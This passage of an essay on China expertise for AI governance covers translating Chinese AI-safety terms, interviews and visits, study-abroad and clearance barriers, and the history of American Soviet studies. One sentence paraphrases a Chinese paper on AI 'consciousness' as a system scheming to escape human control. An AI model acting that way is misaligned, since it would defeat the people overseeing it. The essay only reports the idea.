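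To learn what the word covers in practice, a researcher has to look at what regulators require of companies. A standard released in March 2025 lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Companies must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update them at least once a month. China Media Project concludes that the party-state puts political security first. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, includes a note that the rules mainly target content the party finds objectionable. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version from TC260 mentioned AI that helps to make chemical or biological weapons, so someone on the committee evidently understood the word more broadly. A later draft left out the mention of these weapons.

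People who work with these documents still disagree about what they mean. Matt Sheehan argues that AI *anquan* has begun to include international concerns about catastrophic risk, and Scott Singer saw the companies' pledge as a sign of agreement with Western developers. China Media Project disputes both readings, noting that 10 of the 17 companies had also contributed to the standard and so probably understood the pledge in the same political terms. Better Chinese would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how much weight to give the drafting history.

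One of China Media Project's tests required almost no Chinese to run. The project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, and two of them offered only assurances about the government's good work. But the idea came from a set of Chinese sample questions that treats such efforts as a threat to national unity, and a researcher who had not read it might never have thought of the question.

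Even a correct translation can mislead. In his 2021 paper, Huang Tiejun warns of "uncontrollability of consciousness", which an English reader will take to be about whether machines have feelings. According to Logogram, "consciousness" in parts of the paper means something closer to a system's awareness of its own situation and its scheming to escape human control. In a diplomatic example from The Loop, Chinese officials said during the 2020–22 freeze in relations with Australia that both sides should "meet each other halfway", by which they meant that Australia should change course. A model might well explain either phrase if asked, but the reader would first have to suspect that it needed explaining.

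Other kinds of interpretation consist mostly of comparing texts, which machines should do well. After a Politburo study session on AI in 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the Chinese government had for the first time spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. A model with a complete archive could check whether the phrase was new faster than a person could. The newsletter also suggested that new safety standards might now come sooner. To judge that, a reader needs to know what followed similar phrases in the past.

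Benchmarks provide little evidence about judgements like that. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested more than ten language models on Chinese and English policy documents and found that they had particular difficulty judging whether an action complied with a policy. But every question could be answered from the document itself, and the meaning of *anquan* in the 2024 sentence cannot be determined that way.

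Fluent readers can closely compare a larger set of texts. In spring 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 documents line by line in the original languages, 30 of them Chinese, and extracted 430 passages on risks and governance. They found that China and the United States agreed strongly on transparent and reliable AI, but only weakly on privacy. Close reading often revealed differences. For example, the government think tank CAICT tests models for hazardous chemicals, which resembles the American concern about chemical weapons, but it classifies these tests under content security, together with gambling and pornography.

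A careful reader of a translation could have noticed that too. The study cites published translations of several Chinese documents, including CSET's version of a TC260 standard, but it had no comparison group of coders who didn't know Chinese. Such a group could now code machine translations of the 30 Chinese documents. If they found most of the same 241 Chinese passages and rated them similarly, fluency would matter less for this kind of work than the second side believes. Adding a group of fluent coders who had never lived in China would show whether residence makes a difference.

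### Asking people in person

Some information is not in any document. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that their method may miss unpublished context and details of how officials carry out policy, and they recommend interviews with experts. Interviews can happen by video, but visitors to China also hear what comes up between meetings.

Alvin Graylin returned from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai with a ranked list of what Chinese contacts wanted from the United States. The most frequent request, according to the report by Graylin and colleagues, was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Huawei had accepted that it would stay on the lists, so it did not ask to be removed. Complaints about tariffs had faded. An analyst abroad could have found most of these grievances in the press, but not their order of importance.

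Contacts close to the regulators also told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, which answers the *anquan* question more directly than any of the official texts do. Graylin reported that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they reach through partners abroad. Wu and colleagues had looked for evidence of foreign cloud computing in the job postings and found none.

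Contacts have their own reasons for what they tell visitors. Several argued that American chip restrictions made AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power would cut corners on testing. They may be right, but they would also gain if the restrictions ended. Laboratory leaders said that the government had not pressured them to stop releasing their models for download. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the leaders may not have known, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned controls were narrower than they sounded. Noticing the conflict between these accounts required both reading the news and talking to the laboratories.

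Visitors to the same event can also leave with different impressions. Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo, whose account focused more on China's safety institutes, thought Chinese thinking on safety had changed greatly in a year and called Xi Jinping's remarks on it groundbreaking. Both could be right about the people they met. Kristy Loke, who wrote another part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, was not one of the visitors and explained China's strategy of openness mainly through Xi's speech and articles in a party journal, which anyone can read from abroad.

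Toner spent nine months in Beijing in 2018, studying Mandarin and learning about Chinese AI, and returned for five days in 2025 for the Shanghai conference. She told ChinaTalk mostly about the size of the conference and the robots walking around. Her most useful observation came from a Chatham House discussion, where the Chinese organisers could not agree among themselves on whether to discuss only superintelligence or also broader questions of development. A joint statement would have hidden that division. But Toner did not say where the discussion took place, or that she could have learned of the division only in China, and she might have learned as much at a meeting in Europe.

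Short visits like these show that people learn things from conversation that they don't get from documents, but not that a specialist needs to have lived in China. None of the visitors compared their understanding with that of a fluent colleague who hadn't lived there. Long residence may help a specialist more with knowing whom to ask and recognising a polite evasion than with learning the kinds of things a traveller could report after a week.

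The next Shanghai conference would be a good occasion to test whether attending in person improves researchers' forecasts more than video calls do. Researchers who were going and those staying at home could all answer twenty questions beforehand, such as whether Beijing would restrict exports of AI models within a year. Those at home would spend the week on video calls with Chinese contacts, and everyone would answer again at the end. Later events would show whose answers had improved more. If both groups included people who had lived in China, the organisers could also test the value of residence by comparing them with people who spoke Chinese equally well but had not lived there.

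## Where new specialists will come from: study abroad, visas and security clearances

AI governance organisations have rarely paid for the longest part of a China specialist's training. Kayla Blomquist, for example, had already studied Mandarin and worked in China when she became a GovAI fellow. Few non-profits could provide such training or experience themselves, so they depend on universities and governments. But far fewer Americans now take the first step of studying in China, according to Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026).

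| Academic year | Americans studying in China for credit |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

The decline began before the pandemic. The number peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026), and had fallen by about a fifth by 2018/19. A separate count was lower still. Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador until January 2025, had his staff contact Chinese universities, and they found 1,104 American students, as the former diplomat Beatrice Camp recounts in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*

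These figures are a poor guide to the supply of specialists. Most of the students are undergraduates on programmes too short for them to learn to read a regulation in Chinese. The figures count students who earn credit for study abroad, so they probably leave out Americans who take a whole degree in China, such as the Schwarzman Scholars at Tsinghua. AI governance is also a small field. If one in fifty of the 1,749 students went into it, it would gain 35 recruits a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 100 people in the field work on coordination between China and the West. But the few students who stay long enough to become useful also get offers from governments, companies and universities.

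### The US-China Education Trust study

*America's China Talent Challenge*, published by the US-China Education Trust in March 2026, is the most detailed recent account of the decline. The trust, a Washington non-profit, set up a working group under David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, including 12 American universities, the FBI and China's education ministry. Most members went to Beijing in December to meet Chinese scholars and officials, and Americans who run programmes there.

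The group relied on conversations, not a survey, so it cannot show how common each problem is. Its members favour exchange, which is also the trust's mission. The US Embassy in Beijing paid for the study, and Peking University's Yenching Academy helped host the visit. One member, Dennis Wilder, was a senior CIA official, so the group had some experience of security work. The group predicts a "critical shortage" of specialists with on-the-ground experience within a decade, as current ones retire, but this is hard to check because it doesn't estimate how many specialists there are or when they will retire.

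The American government used to pay for much of this training. The Fulbright programme, which sends scholars abroad, stopped operating in China in 2020. The Boren Awards, the Critical Language Scholarship and a language programme for school pupils no longer send anyone to the mainland either. Cuts at the Education Department have also severely weakened the university centres and fellowships that grew out of the National Defense Education Act of 1958. *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Rosie Levine, the trust's director, and the political scientist Rush Doshi, describes these cuts. The Chinese government offers scholarships, but many American students are reluctant to accept them.

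The working group wants Washington to restore these programmes and create a new fellowship for serious scholars of China. It asks federal agencies to explain which activities in China could cause trouble with a security clearance, and universities to prepare travellers better. It also proposes that the two governments hold regular talks on education, as they already do on trade and finance.

Another of its eight recommendations would give the social sciences and humanities more freedom under research security rules than science and engineering. The group looked only at training in the social sciences and humanities, but AI governance also involves science and engineering. A doctoral student who interviews officials about AI rules is doing social science, but if the same student visits the Shanghai AI Laboratory to learn how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, a university compliance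 office may treat the visit as engineering.

Levine and Doshi proposed that Trump and Xi endorse particular programmes at their September 2026 summit. They argued that Xi's public support would give participants some protection from China's security services. Xi instead invited 100,000 young Americans to visit over five years, double his 2023 target, which Chinese state media say the country has already met. Fulbright and the other programmes were still suspended in October, according to the journalist Michelle Ng's *Should young Americans study in China?* (2026). Most of the visits under the earlier invitation lasted one to three weeks. The working group expects them to have no direct effect on the supply of specialists for some years.

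### Security clearances

Many students fear that time in China will keep them from getting a security clearance, the permission to see classified information that many government jobs require. The fear has some basis. By September 2019 the FBI had questioned at least five Americans who had studied at the Yenching Academy about whether Chinese intelligence had co-opted them, according to ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019). In November 2026 the FBI was trying to counter these fears, according to The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students’ careers?* (2026).

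The published rules are less forbidding than students tend to think. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a RAND guide (Walsh, Beaghley et al., 2026), lists 13 guidelines for judging applicants, which cover debts, drugs and crime as well as foreign influence. Very few facts automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials look at an applicant's whole history, including whether someone could use any of it to pressure them. None of the guidelines is specifically about study abroad. But under the one on foreign influence, officials are meant to consider whether a country is known to target Americans for secrets, so a close friend in Beijing will count more heavily against an applicant than one in Paris.

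Results under that guideline vary. In June 2026, an administrative judge in the Defense Department's clearance system found that an applicant had answered the concerns about foreign influence (Hale, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*). Three weeks later, another judge refused a different applicant because of such concerns (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*). The guideline covers ties to any country, so these two decisions are little evidence of how people who have studied in China usually fare.

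Levine told The PIE News that there was no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. That may be because the experience does no harm, or because nobody has compared the results. The government could settle this by publishing approval rates for similar applicants with and without a year in China.

Students can't find out in advance how their security vetting would go. An agency starts vetting only after making a conditional job offer, perhaps five years after the student had to choose between Beijing and Taipei. A researcher at an AI safety non-profit may never need a clearance, so the uncertainty matters more to people who hope to move between think tanks and government. Those are often the people that policy organisations most want to hire.

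### Visas, detention and recruitment by spies

China refuses visas to some American scholars because of their work. According to Meredith Chen's *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?* (2026), it has made visas harder to get and tightened its controls on visiting scholars. The authorities detain a few of the people who do get in, or impose exit bans that forbid them to leave the country.

The working group calls incidents involving American students and scholars extremely rare, but two cases in 2026 alarmed researchers. In March the US government declared that China was wrongfully detaining Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist. By August China had held him for 653 days, according to the Foley Foundation, which campaigns for American hostages.

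The second case is closer to the work of a policy organisation. Min Zin, an American who runs a think tank on Myanmar, flew to Kunming on 3 June for an academic conference, and the authorities detained him inside the airport. He had a valid visa, which he had used for earlier conferences in China (Holland and Martina, 2026, *US designates American held by China as wrongfully detained*). China's foreign ministry said he was suspected of espionage (NPR, 2026, *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism*). In August, Washington declared him wrongfully detained, though China denies that it wrongfully detains anyone.

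An AI policy analyst attending a conference in China is in a situation more like Min Zin's than a language student's. Min Zin's invitation and uneventful earlier trips did not protect him. But he was a former activist from a country whose government Beijing supports, and an analyst who studies technical standards probably runs a smaller risk. The risk is hard to estimate more precisely because rights groups' estimates of how many Americans China unjustly holds or prevents from leaving range from a dozen to hundreds.

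Chinese intelligence officers have also approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. The best-known recruit is Glenn Duffie Shriver, who answered an advertisement in Shanghai for someone to write a political essay. He later took about $70,000 from Chinese officers while applying to the State Department and the CIA, and an American court sent him to prison in 2011. Requests for short paid papers are common in policy research, so a young analyst could easily miss the danger.

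China can also sanction an entire institute. On 22 March 2021 the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans and four institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, one of Europe's largest centres for research on China. It barred the ten people and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted the sanctioned people and institutions from doing business with China.

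China's 2021 sanctions on MERICS affected staff who had never written about Xinjiang, and gave Chinese scholars a reason to avoid working with anyone at the institute. MERICS has continued to publish from Berlin, and comparing its work before and after the sanctions might show how much fluent researchers lose without access to China. The loss could take years to appear, because staff who had already lived in China would still be using what they learned there.

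### Restrictions on American universities

Some of the barriers are American. A Florida law restricts public universities from accepting grants from, or partnering with, seven "countries of concern". Universities there held back offers to Chinese graduate students because they were unsure whether the law applied, according to ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024). The trust's working group found that public universities in some states had cancelled study trips and banned orders of books and datasets from China. In August 2026 the University of North Carolina ended its study programme in China. Levine and Doshi link that decision to new and unclear federal restrictions.

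Private universities have kept more of their ties to China than state universities have, though they have lost some. If the gap widens, an employer that requires candidates to have spent time in China will recruit mostly from a few expensive universities. Someone who learned good Mandarin at a state university in Florida may never have had the chance to go.

### How far to be cautious

One can make the security case without treating every student as a potential spy. In 2025, American counterintelligence agencies told universities that foreign adversaries were increasingly exploiting their openness (Export Compliance Daily, *US warns of rising export control risks for academia researchers*, 2025). Even people who built their careers on years in China question whether young Americans should now do the same. In the decades after China reopened, American scholars could spend months in remote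 villages, interviewing local officials and reading archives. A student who goes today may take a larger risk and learn less, because the authorities let visitors see less.

The working group draws the opposite conclusion from the same change. It argues that as censorship spreads to Chinese media and official data, outsiders have a greater need for people who can see conditions for themselves. It adds that researchers in China are best placed to find out which archives are open and which subjects they can still study. Both sides could be right, because researchers may learn less from each visit than they once did but also have fewer other sources to replace it.

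The case for living in China for a long time is weaker for specialists in AI governance than for people who study a subject such as village politics, because much of the evidence on AI governance is public. The risk also depends on what the traveller knows. Someone who only reads draft standards has much less confidential information to reveal than someone who works on tests of unreleased models, which some safety organisations run for AI companies. An employee who has seen the results of those tests should probably not take a laptop to Shanghai, and perhaps should not go at all.

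### Staff of Chinese nationality or heritage

More than 254,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2025/26, about 114,000 of them in graduate school, according to Childs (2026), writing for the Institute of International Education. These students are an obvious source of specialists. A graduate who grew up in China needs no Mandarin classes, and may recognise an official phrase from school or have a former classmate at a Chinese AI developer. Many such graduates have wanted to stay. A CSET study cited in The Wire China's *London Deal Offers Little Solace for Chinese Students* (2025) found that, of roughly 55,000 Chinese nationals who completed American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015, about 90 per cent were still in the country in 2017.

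It has become harder to plan on hiring Chinese students in the United States. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, according to FDD's *State Department Announces Plans to Revoke Chinese Student Visas* (2025). That August Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students. A rule limiting foreign students' stays to four years was due to take effect in 2026, but a court blocked it in September.

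The government has since proposed a fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States for a year, or up to three in scientific and technical fields. Universities would have to pay $70,000 for a student's first application and $30,000 for an extension, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). The first fee is more than three times what GovAI's Washington fellowship paid in 2026. The proposal is not yet in force, but an American non-profit that wants to hire a Chinese graduate should ask a lawyer about it before making an offer.

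Chinese researchers also face suspicion. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, drew wide criticism, and the Biden administration closed it. In *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, Samson (2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, says a "China Initiative 2.0" has begun. Most of the investigations Fisher described had not led to charges, perhaps because the suspicions were weak or the cases were at an early stage, but an investigation can damage a career either way.

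Employers need to distinguish nationality from heritage. Chinese citizens cannot get an American security clearance, because only US citizens are eligible. Americans whose parents came from China can get one, though relatives who still live there may count as a source of foreign influence. The Lowy Institute's *Lost in translation* reports that Australian vetting also treats continuing foreign ties as a risk. These rules address a real concern, since the Chinese authorities can put pressure on someone through their family. But that danger depends on the person's ties and on what they know, so a colleague of European descent with a spouse from Chengdu may be just as exposed.

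A small organisation can therefore base its rules on people's roles. Anyone who handles unreleased models or confidential government material should answer the same questions about close foreign ties, and no one else should have to answer them. The organisation can let a Chinese employee leave their name off a paper that might cause trouble for their parents. It should not expect Chinese employees to use family friends as sources. It also should not assume that every Chinese colleague is a China specialist, since a Chinese engineer may know no more about how TC260 works than any other engineer.

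### National programmes outside the United States

Australia has also tried to train people who understand China, spending more than $40.6 million since 2023 on its shortage of Mandarin speakers, according to the Lowy Institute article. In 2015 fewer than 400 students without a Chinese family background took Mandarin in their last year of school. The article's author was the only candidate at a Mandarin exam in Sydney in 2026. The article does not report how many people the money has trained, and the school figure predates the spending, so it can't show whether the spending has worked. In May 2026 the government conceded that Asian language learning had suffered a "sustained decline".

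Britain has funded Mandarin teaching for both pupils and officials. The Mandarin Excellence Programme began in English schools in 2016 and aimed to have 5,000 pupils on the way to fluency by 2020. That target measured enrolment, but employers need to know how many pupils became fluent adults. A pupil who joined at 11 in the first year would be about 21 in 2026, just old enough to apply for a first fellowship. For officials, the government promised in 2023 to double funding for a programme that teaches them about China and includes Mandarin lessons.

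Germany's research ministry has funded China projects at universities since 2017. The Netherlands and Sweden have put more weight on advising government. Dutch ministries take their questions to researchers through a China Knowledge Network. Sweden opened a national China centre at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in 2021, and within months China sanctioned its director, Björn Jerdén, along with MERICS. Such a centre can answer a ministry's question within a month, which a school programme can't. But it has to recruit people who already know China, so it adds few new specialists unless it also trains beginners.

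Spending and enrolment figures don't show which approach works best. An evaluation useful to employers would follow the people in each programme for five or ten years. It would report how many learned to read an official document in Chinese, what that cost per person, and how many then used the language at work.

### What a small organisation can do

Taiwan is the easiest place to send someone for language study. The number of Americans studying there for credit reached a record in 2024/25, and a US congressional commission has named an American-Taiwanese education scheme as a model for expanding Mandarin teaching, according to The Star's *US commission wants more Mandarin language courses*. Someone who trains in Taipei will have to get used to the mainland's simplified characters, and will not meet mainland regulators or learn how their offices work. Taiwan is probably enough for a job that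 is mainly reading standards and regulations. An organisation that also needs contacts in Beijing can get them through an adviser or short visits.

Heritage speakers living in the West are the quickest source of new specialists. Many speak Mandarin at home but read it less well, so an employer should test them on a real document, such as a page of a draft standard, before deciding what training they need. A year of reading classes and a course on Chinese institutions would cost far less than teaching the language from scratch. Job advertisements should say whether a post requires a security clearance or travel to China, because some good candidates will otherwise assume it requires both and not apply.

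Before anyone travels, the organisation should put its advice in writing, even if it only fills a page. The advice should name the person who approves trips and state that staff can decline a trip without harm to their careers. It should also explain that an invitation does not guarantee safety, and that staff must report any offer of money for a paper before accepting it. Travellers should take a clean phone and laptop, with no drafts or contact lists that could endanger someone in China. They should check in with a colleague at agreed times, especially on arrival, and the colleague should know which embassy to call if a traveller misses a check-in.

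Travellers should keep a record of each trip, including dates, who paid and any foreigners they stayed in touch with. Applicants for American security clearances have to report much of this years later, and Walsh and colleagues warn that leaving information out can itself lead to a denial. To protect the names of Chinese contacts, travellers should record them only after coming home.

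## How the United States built Soviet studies, and why it declined

Soviet studies in the United States is probably the best-documented case of a country building expertise on a rival from almost nothing. When Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March 1946, the US government employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union. Two years later, the new Central Intelligence Agency had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian. By 1957, Soviet studies had its own journal and monograph series, and its graduate students were finding jobs in the growing universities.

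Much of the documentation comes from one historian, David Engerman, who wrote *Know Your Enemy* (2009). He gives the staff numbers in *The Cold War's Organization Man* (Humanities, 2009). In the ChinaTalk interview *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, he says Samuel Harper, a leading Russia specialist of the 1920s, thought his field consisted of "freaks and nuts" and counted himself among them.

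### From wartime classes to university centres

Soviet studies in the United States began with language courses. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Cornell University historian Philip Mosely organised an intensive Russian programme at the university. It introduced the future political scientist Robert Tucker and the future sociologist Alex Inkeles to the language. Army and Navy courses then trained dozens of other future experts, including the historians Martin Malia and Richard Pipes.

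The war also brought hundreds of scholars into government. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA, organised its researchers by region instead of by academic subject, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a lecture Engerman gave in 2010. One of the researchers' tasks was to work out how much American military aid the Soviet economy could absorb.

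After 1945 many of these people moved to universities, and foundations helped pay for their work. The Rockefeller Foundation backed Columbia University's Russian Institute, which opened in 1946 with former OSS staff at its core. Harvard's Russian Research Center followed in 1948. The Carnegie Corporation and the much richer Ford Foundation also supported the field. Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that foundation officials had worked behind the scenes on the wartime programmes, so the funders already knew the scholars and government officials. The field produced more academic books on the Soviet Union in the 1950s than in the previous half-century.

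### Philip Mosely

Mosely moved between all three groups. He had spent 1930 to 1932 in Moscow, working in the archives for his doctorate and finding food through friends. He married a Russian woman. Few Americans knew the country as well, but he still called the Soviet Union a "defender of peace" as Stalin's purges accelerated. His case shows that living in a country doesn't guarantee sound judgement about its government.

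During the war Mosely left Cornell for the State Department and went with the secretary of state to conferences in Moscow and Potsdam. He also advised the Rockefeller Foundation, then joined the Columbia institute it supported and became its director in 1951. He was the first chair of the Joint Committee on Slavic Studies, which coordinated the field nationally.

Mosely's positions fitted together in his project to pay Soviet émigrés to write about what they had seen. The Ford Foundation sent money through the East European Fund, whose board included Mosely. The money went to a research programme that he had built at Columbia and that his student Alexander Dallin ran. This arrangement probably saved a lot of time, but it also meant that outsiders had little say in what the field studied. Engerman notes that the men who did have a say were mostly from Columbia and Harvard.

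Mosely's contacts could not protect him from suspicion. In January 1954, he learned that the government had revoked his security clearances, mainly because he had once belonged to an organisation of Asia specialists that included some Communists. At the time, he held top-secret clearances at nine agencies. He and his lawyers collected more than fifty statements from relatives, ambassadors, intelligence officers and others, and it still took six months to get the clearances back. A young analyst who loses a clearance today would be unlikely to have such well-placed contacts to help recover it.

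From 1954 Mosely directed studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he brought scholars and officials together. He helped set up the Dartmouth Conferences, an early track two dialogue between Americans and Soviets. Engerman thinks these informal meetings helped prepare the arms-control agreements of the 1960s.

### Newspapers, captured files and émigrés

Most Westerners could not enter the Soviet Union until 1955. The founders of the field had often worked there before the war, but their students had to learn about the country from abroad, so much of the Joint Committee's work was finding them things to read. In 1953 its members were deciding which American libraries should hold which Soviet periodicals, and trying to stop postal inspectors from seizing them. In 1956 they organised a microfilm edition of the Library of Congress's holdings and sent Malia to arrange purchases from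 Soviet publishers.

They also organised the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*, which translated and summarised newspaper and magazine articles. Specialists still needed the Russian originals, but the digest was almost the only index to them, and teachers could use the translations in class. It never broke even, and the CIA kept it going with subsidies that were officially secret but known to many people in the field. Most translation projects on Chinese AI have the same commercial problem.

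A very different source was the Communist Party records that the German army seized in Smolensk in 1941 and American forces obtained at the end of the war. At Mosely's suggestion, the Harvard political scientist Merle Fainsod became the first scholar to use them. His book *Smolensk under Soviet Rule* (1958) showed that Moscow's controls, which "looked so all-inclusive and deeply penetrating on paper", often worked badly in practice. Engerman points out in SSRC's *Knowing the Enemy* that Fainsod's own earlier work had to some extent described the controls as they looked on paper. After Fainsod's book, scholars made little use of the records until the late 1970s.

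The early programmes mostly kept émigrés away from politics and had them teach Russian or lecture on culture. When the historian Nicholas Riasanovsky arrived at Berkeley in 1955, his head of department told him he had voted against appointing him because Russians could not be objective about their own history. The fear had some basis, because émigrés often had strong views about the government they had left. The Polish-born scholars Pipes and Zbigniew Brzezinski, who rose quickly, were both firmly anti-Soviet. But Americans had strong views too, so excluding émigrés did not make a department neutral, and it lost their knowledge.

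Once the Soviet Union let scholars in, Americans could study in its archives and universities through exchange programmes. The Ford Foundation and the State Department funded the exchanges, but the Soviet education ministry controlled who came and what they could read. Only one in six of the American participants was a social scientist. In the early 1970s the State Department pressed for more work on contemporary subjects, and the organisers tried to recruit more social scientists but failed. The Soviet government therefore had more influence than the US government over what Americans studied, at least on the exchanges. China's control over visas could have a similar effect on research into its AI policy.

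### What the Air Force got for its money

In 1950 Harvard began the Refugee Interview Project, a large study of Soviet society for the US Air Force. It cost almost $1 million, or about $8 million in 2008 prices. The researchers could not work in the Soviet Union, so they interviewed Soviet citizens in Germany who had refused to go home.

Some Air Force officers hoped the Harvard project would help them choose bombing targets, but the officers who sponsored it wanted good sociology, and that is roughly what they got. The researchers concluded that the Soviet Union was a reasonably stable industrial society whose citizens supported the government, took pride in the country's industrial and military strength, and liked its welfare programmes. They also concluded that these citizens would be unlikely to welcome an invading American army.

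People who had refused to return to the Soviet Union had every reason to describe it as hated and close to collapse, so their more favourable answers are somewhat credible. But they had probably not seen Soviet life for several years, and Engerman thinks the researchers, if anything, understated political repression.

These findings were inconvenient for Americans who wanted to "roll back" Soviet power in Eastern Europe by force. Engerman calls Mosely and his colleagues a moderating influence on policy in the early 1950s, when official rhetoric was at its most confrontational. He points to Operation Solarium, a secret White House strategy exercise that reduced American efforts to challenge Soviet power in Eastern Europe directly. Mosely took part alongside diplomats and admirals, so it is hard to tell how much he and the field's research contributed.

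The Harvard reports seem to have had little effect on the Air Force. In 1953 several senators attacked the project as a waste of money, one dismissing it as "professor theories". The Air Force soon dissolved the institute that had sponsored the project and had little use for the reports after that. Universities gained more from the project. It led to about a dozen specialised books, and many of its junior researchers later held prominent academic posts.

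Economists had more success with a government customer. Their work for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the Air Force had founded, became the basis of the CIA's methods for estimating Soviet output. But President Eisenhower distrusted the estimates because he could not believe that a planned economy was growing faster than a market one.

### The National Defense Education Act

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eleven months later Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into science, mathematics and foreign languages. Title VI, the language section of the law, paid for university centres that taught a language together with the history and politics of the region. It also funded fellowships, research on teaching, and courses for schoolteachers. The National Academies' *Legislative History*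 describes it as a temporary emergency measure, and Congress authorised it for only four years.

Under the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, the federal government would pay up to half of a centre's costs, and the university had to find the rest elsewhere. Until then, most government research on the Soviet Union had gone to Harvard and Columbia. The new funds helped Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan build large programmes of their own. The Act barred any federal control over curriculum or staff.

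Enrolments in Russian rose at once. The table shows figures from the Modern Language Association, an American scholarly body. It combines those given in The Conversation's *Fewer U.S. college students are studying a foreign language* with those in *NYT figures*, a message by Scherr (1996) to a mailing list for Slavic scholars.

| Year | Enrolments in Russian at American colleges |
|---|---|
| 1958 | about 16,000 |
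| 1960 | 31,000 |
| 1961 | 32,700 |
| 1968 | 41,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 |
| 1990 | 44,500 |
| 1995 | 25,000 |
| 2016 | 20,353 |
| 2021 | 17,598 |

The Act was probably not the only cause of the first jump in Russian enrolments. They had almost doubled by 1960, when the new centres had barely started, so Sputnik itself must have prompted many students to enrol. Later changes in enrolment also matched world events more closely than legislation. Enrolments fell by about two-fifths between 1968 and 1980, although Title VI was in force throughout. They peaked in 1990, during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and nearly halved within the next five years. A university that hires Mandarin teachers because of one summit could find their classes half empty a few years later.

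Some of this money went to subjects that had little to do with Washington's worries. The law supported languages and regions in general, and enrolments in Spanish doubled, as did those in Russian. Engerman's article *The ironies of the Iron Curtain* argues that the Cold War enlarged the Slavic humanities until they dominated many of the field's main organisations. Officials wanted to understand the Soviet leadership, but they also paid for many experts on Russian literature. That looks wasteful if the aim was policy advice, though some of these experts must have taught Russian to people who later worked in government.

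### What the experts got wrong

American economists had to work with Soviet statistics that officials had manipulated and perhaps sometimes invented. Officials also changed the criteria every few years to keep the results looking good. Engerman thinks the economists got the general shape of the Soviet economy about right but tended to overestimate its output and living standards.

By the 1970s the specialists could see that Soviet growth was slowing, but few people outside the field took up this finding. The economic historian Chris Miller recalled in the ChinaTalk interview that successive editions of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook kept moving the date when the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The specialists no longer expected that to happen. Engerman partly blames the economists, whose work required such a rare mix of Russian, economics and knowledge of Soviet accounting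 that they had trouble explaining it to others. ChinaTalk's host thought that outsiders may also have found it too much work to listen. AI governance has a similar problem when analysis of China never reaches decision-makers.

The most famous failure is that almost nobody foresaw the end of the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, analysts listed possible futures ranging from a return to Stalinism to complete breakdown, but nearly always predicted that the country would muddle through. Engerman remarks that they "were right until they weren't". Forecasters who learn from a long stable period can easily make this mistake, because predictions of little change have been correct for years.

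Mark Kramer, who studies the Cold War at Harvard, judges the field less harshly in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR* (2025). He agrees that the speed and extent of the changes caught nearly all Western specialists off guard, and that none of their usual theories helped. But Gorbachev did not foresee the changes either. He nearly lost the leadership to Viktor Grishin in 1985, had no plan for radical political reform when he took office, and might never have tried it if his first economic measures had worked. Kramer thinks it is fairer to judge experts on how well they described the Soviet system before 1991 with the little information they had. He calls that record mixed, but thinks much of the scholarship has lasted.

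Kramer is right that a forecaster in 1984 could hardly have predicted a decision Gorbachev had not yet made. But it is still fair to ask whether scholars were studying the right places, because they mostly studied Russia. The Soviet Union contained dozens of major nationalities, and in 1991 it broke apart along the borders of its republics. At Harvard, the historian Michael Karpovich had supervised eight dissertations on the non-Russian peoples, but only one, by Pipes, became a book. The languages were difficult, the regions were hard to visit, and many scholars believed that national identity would fade as the country modernised.

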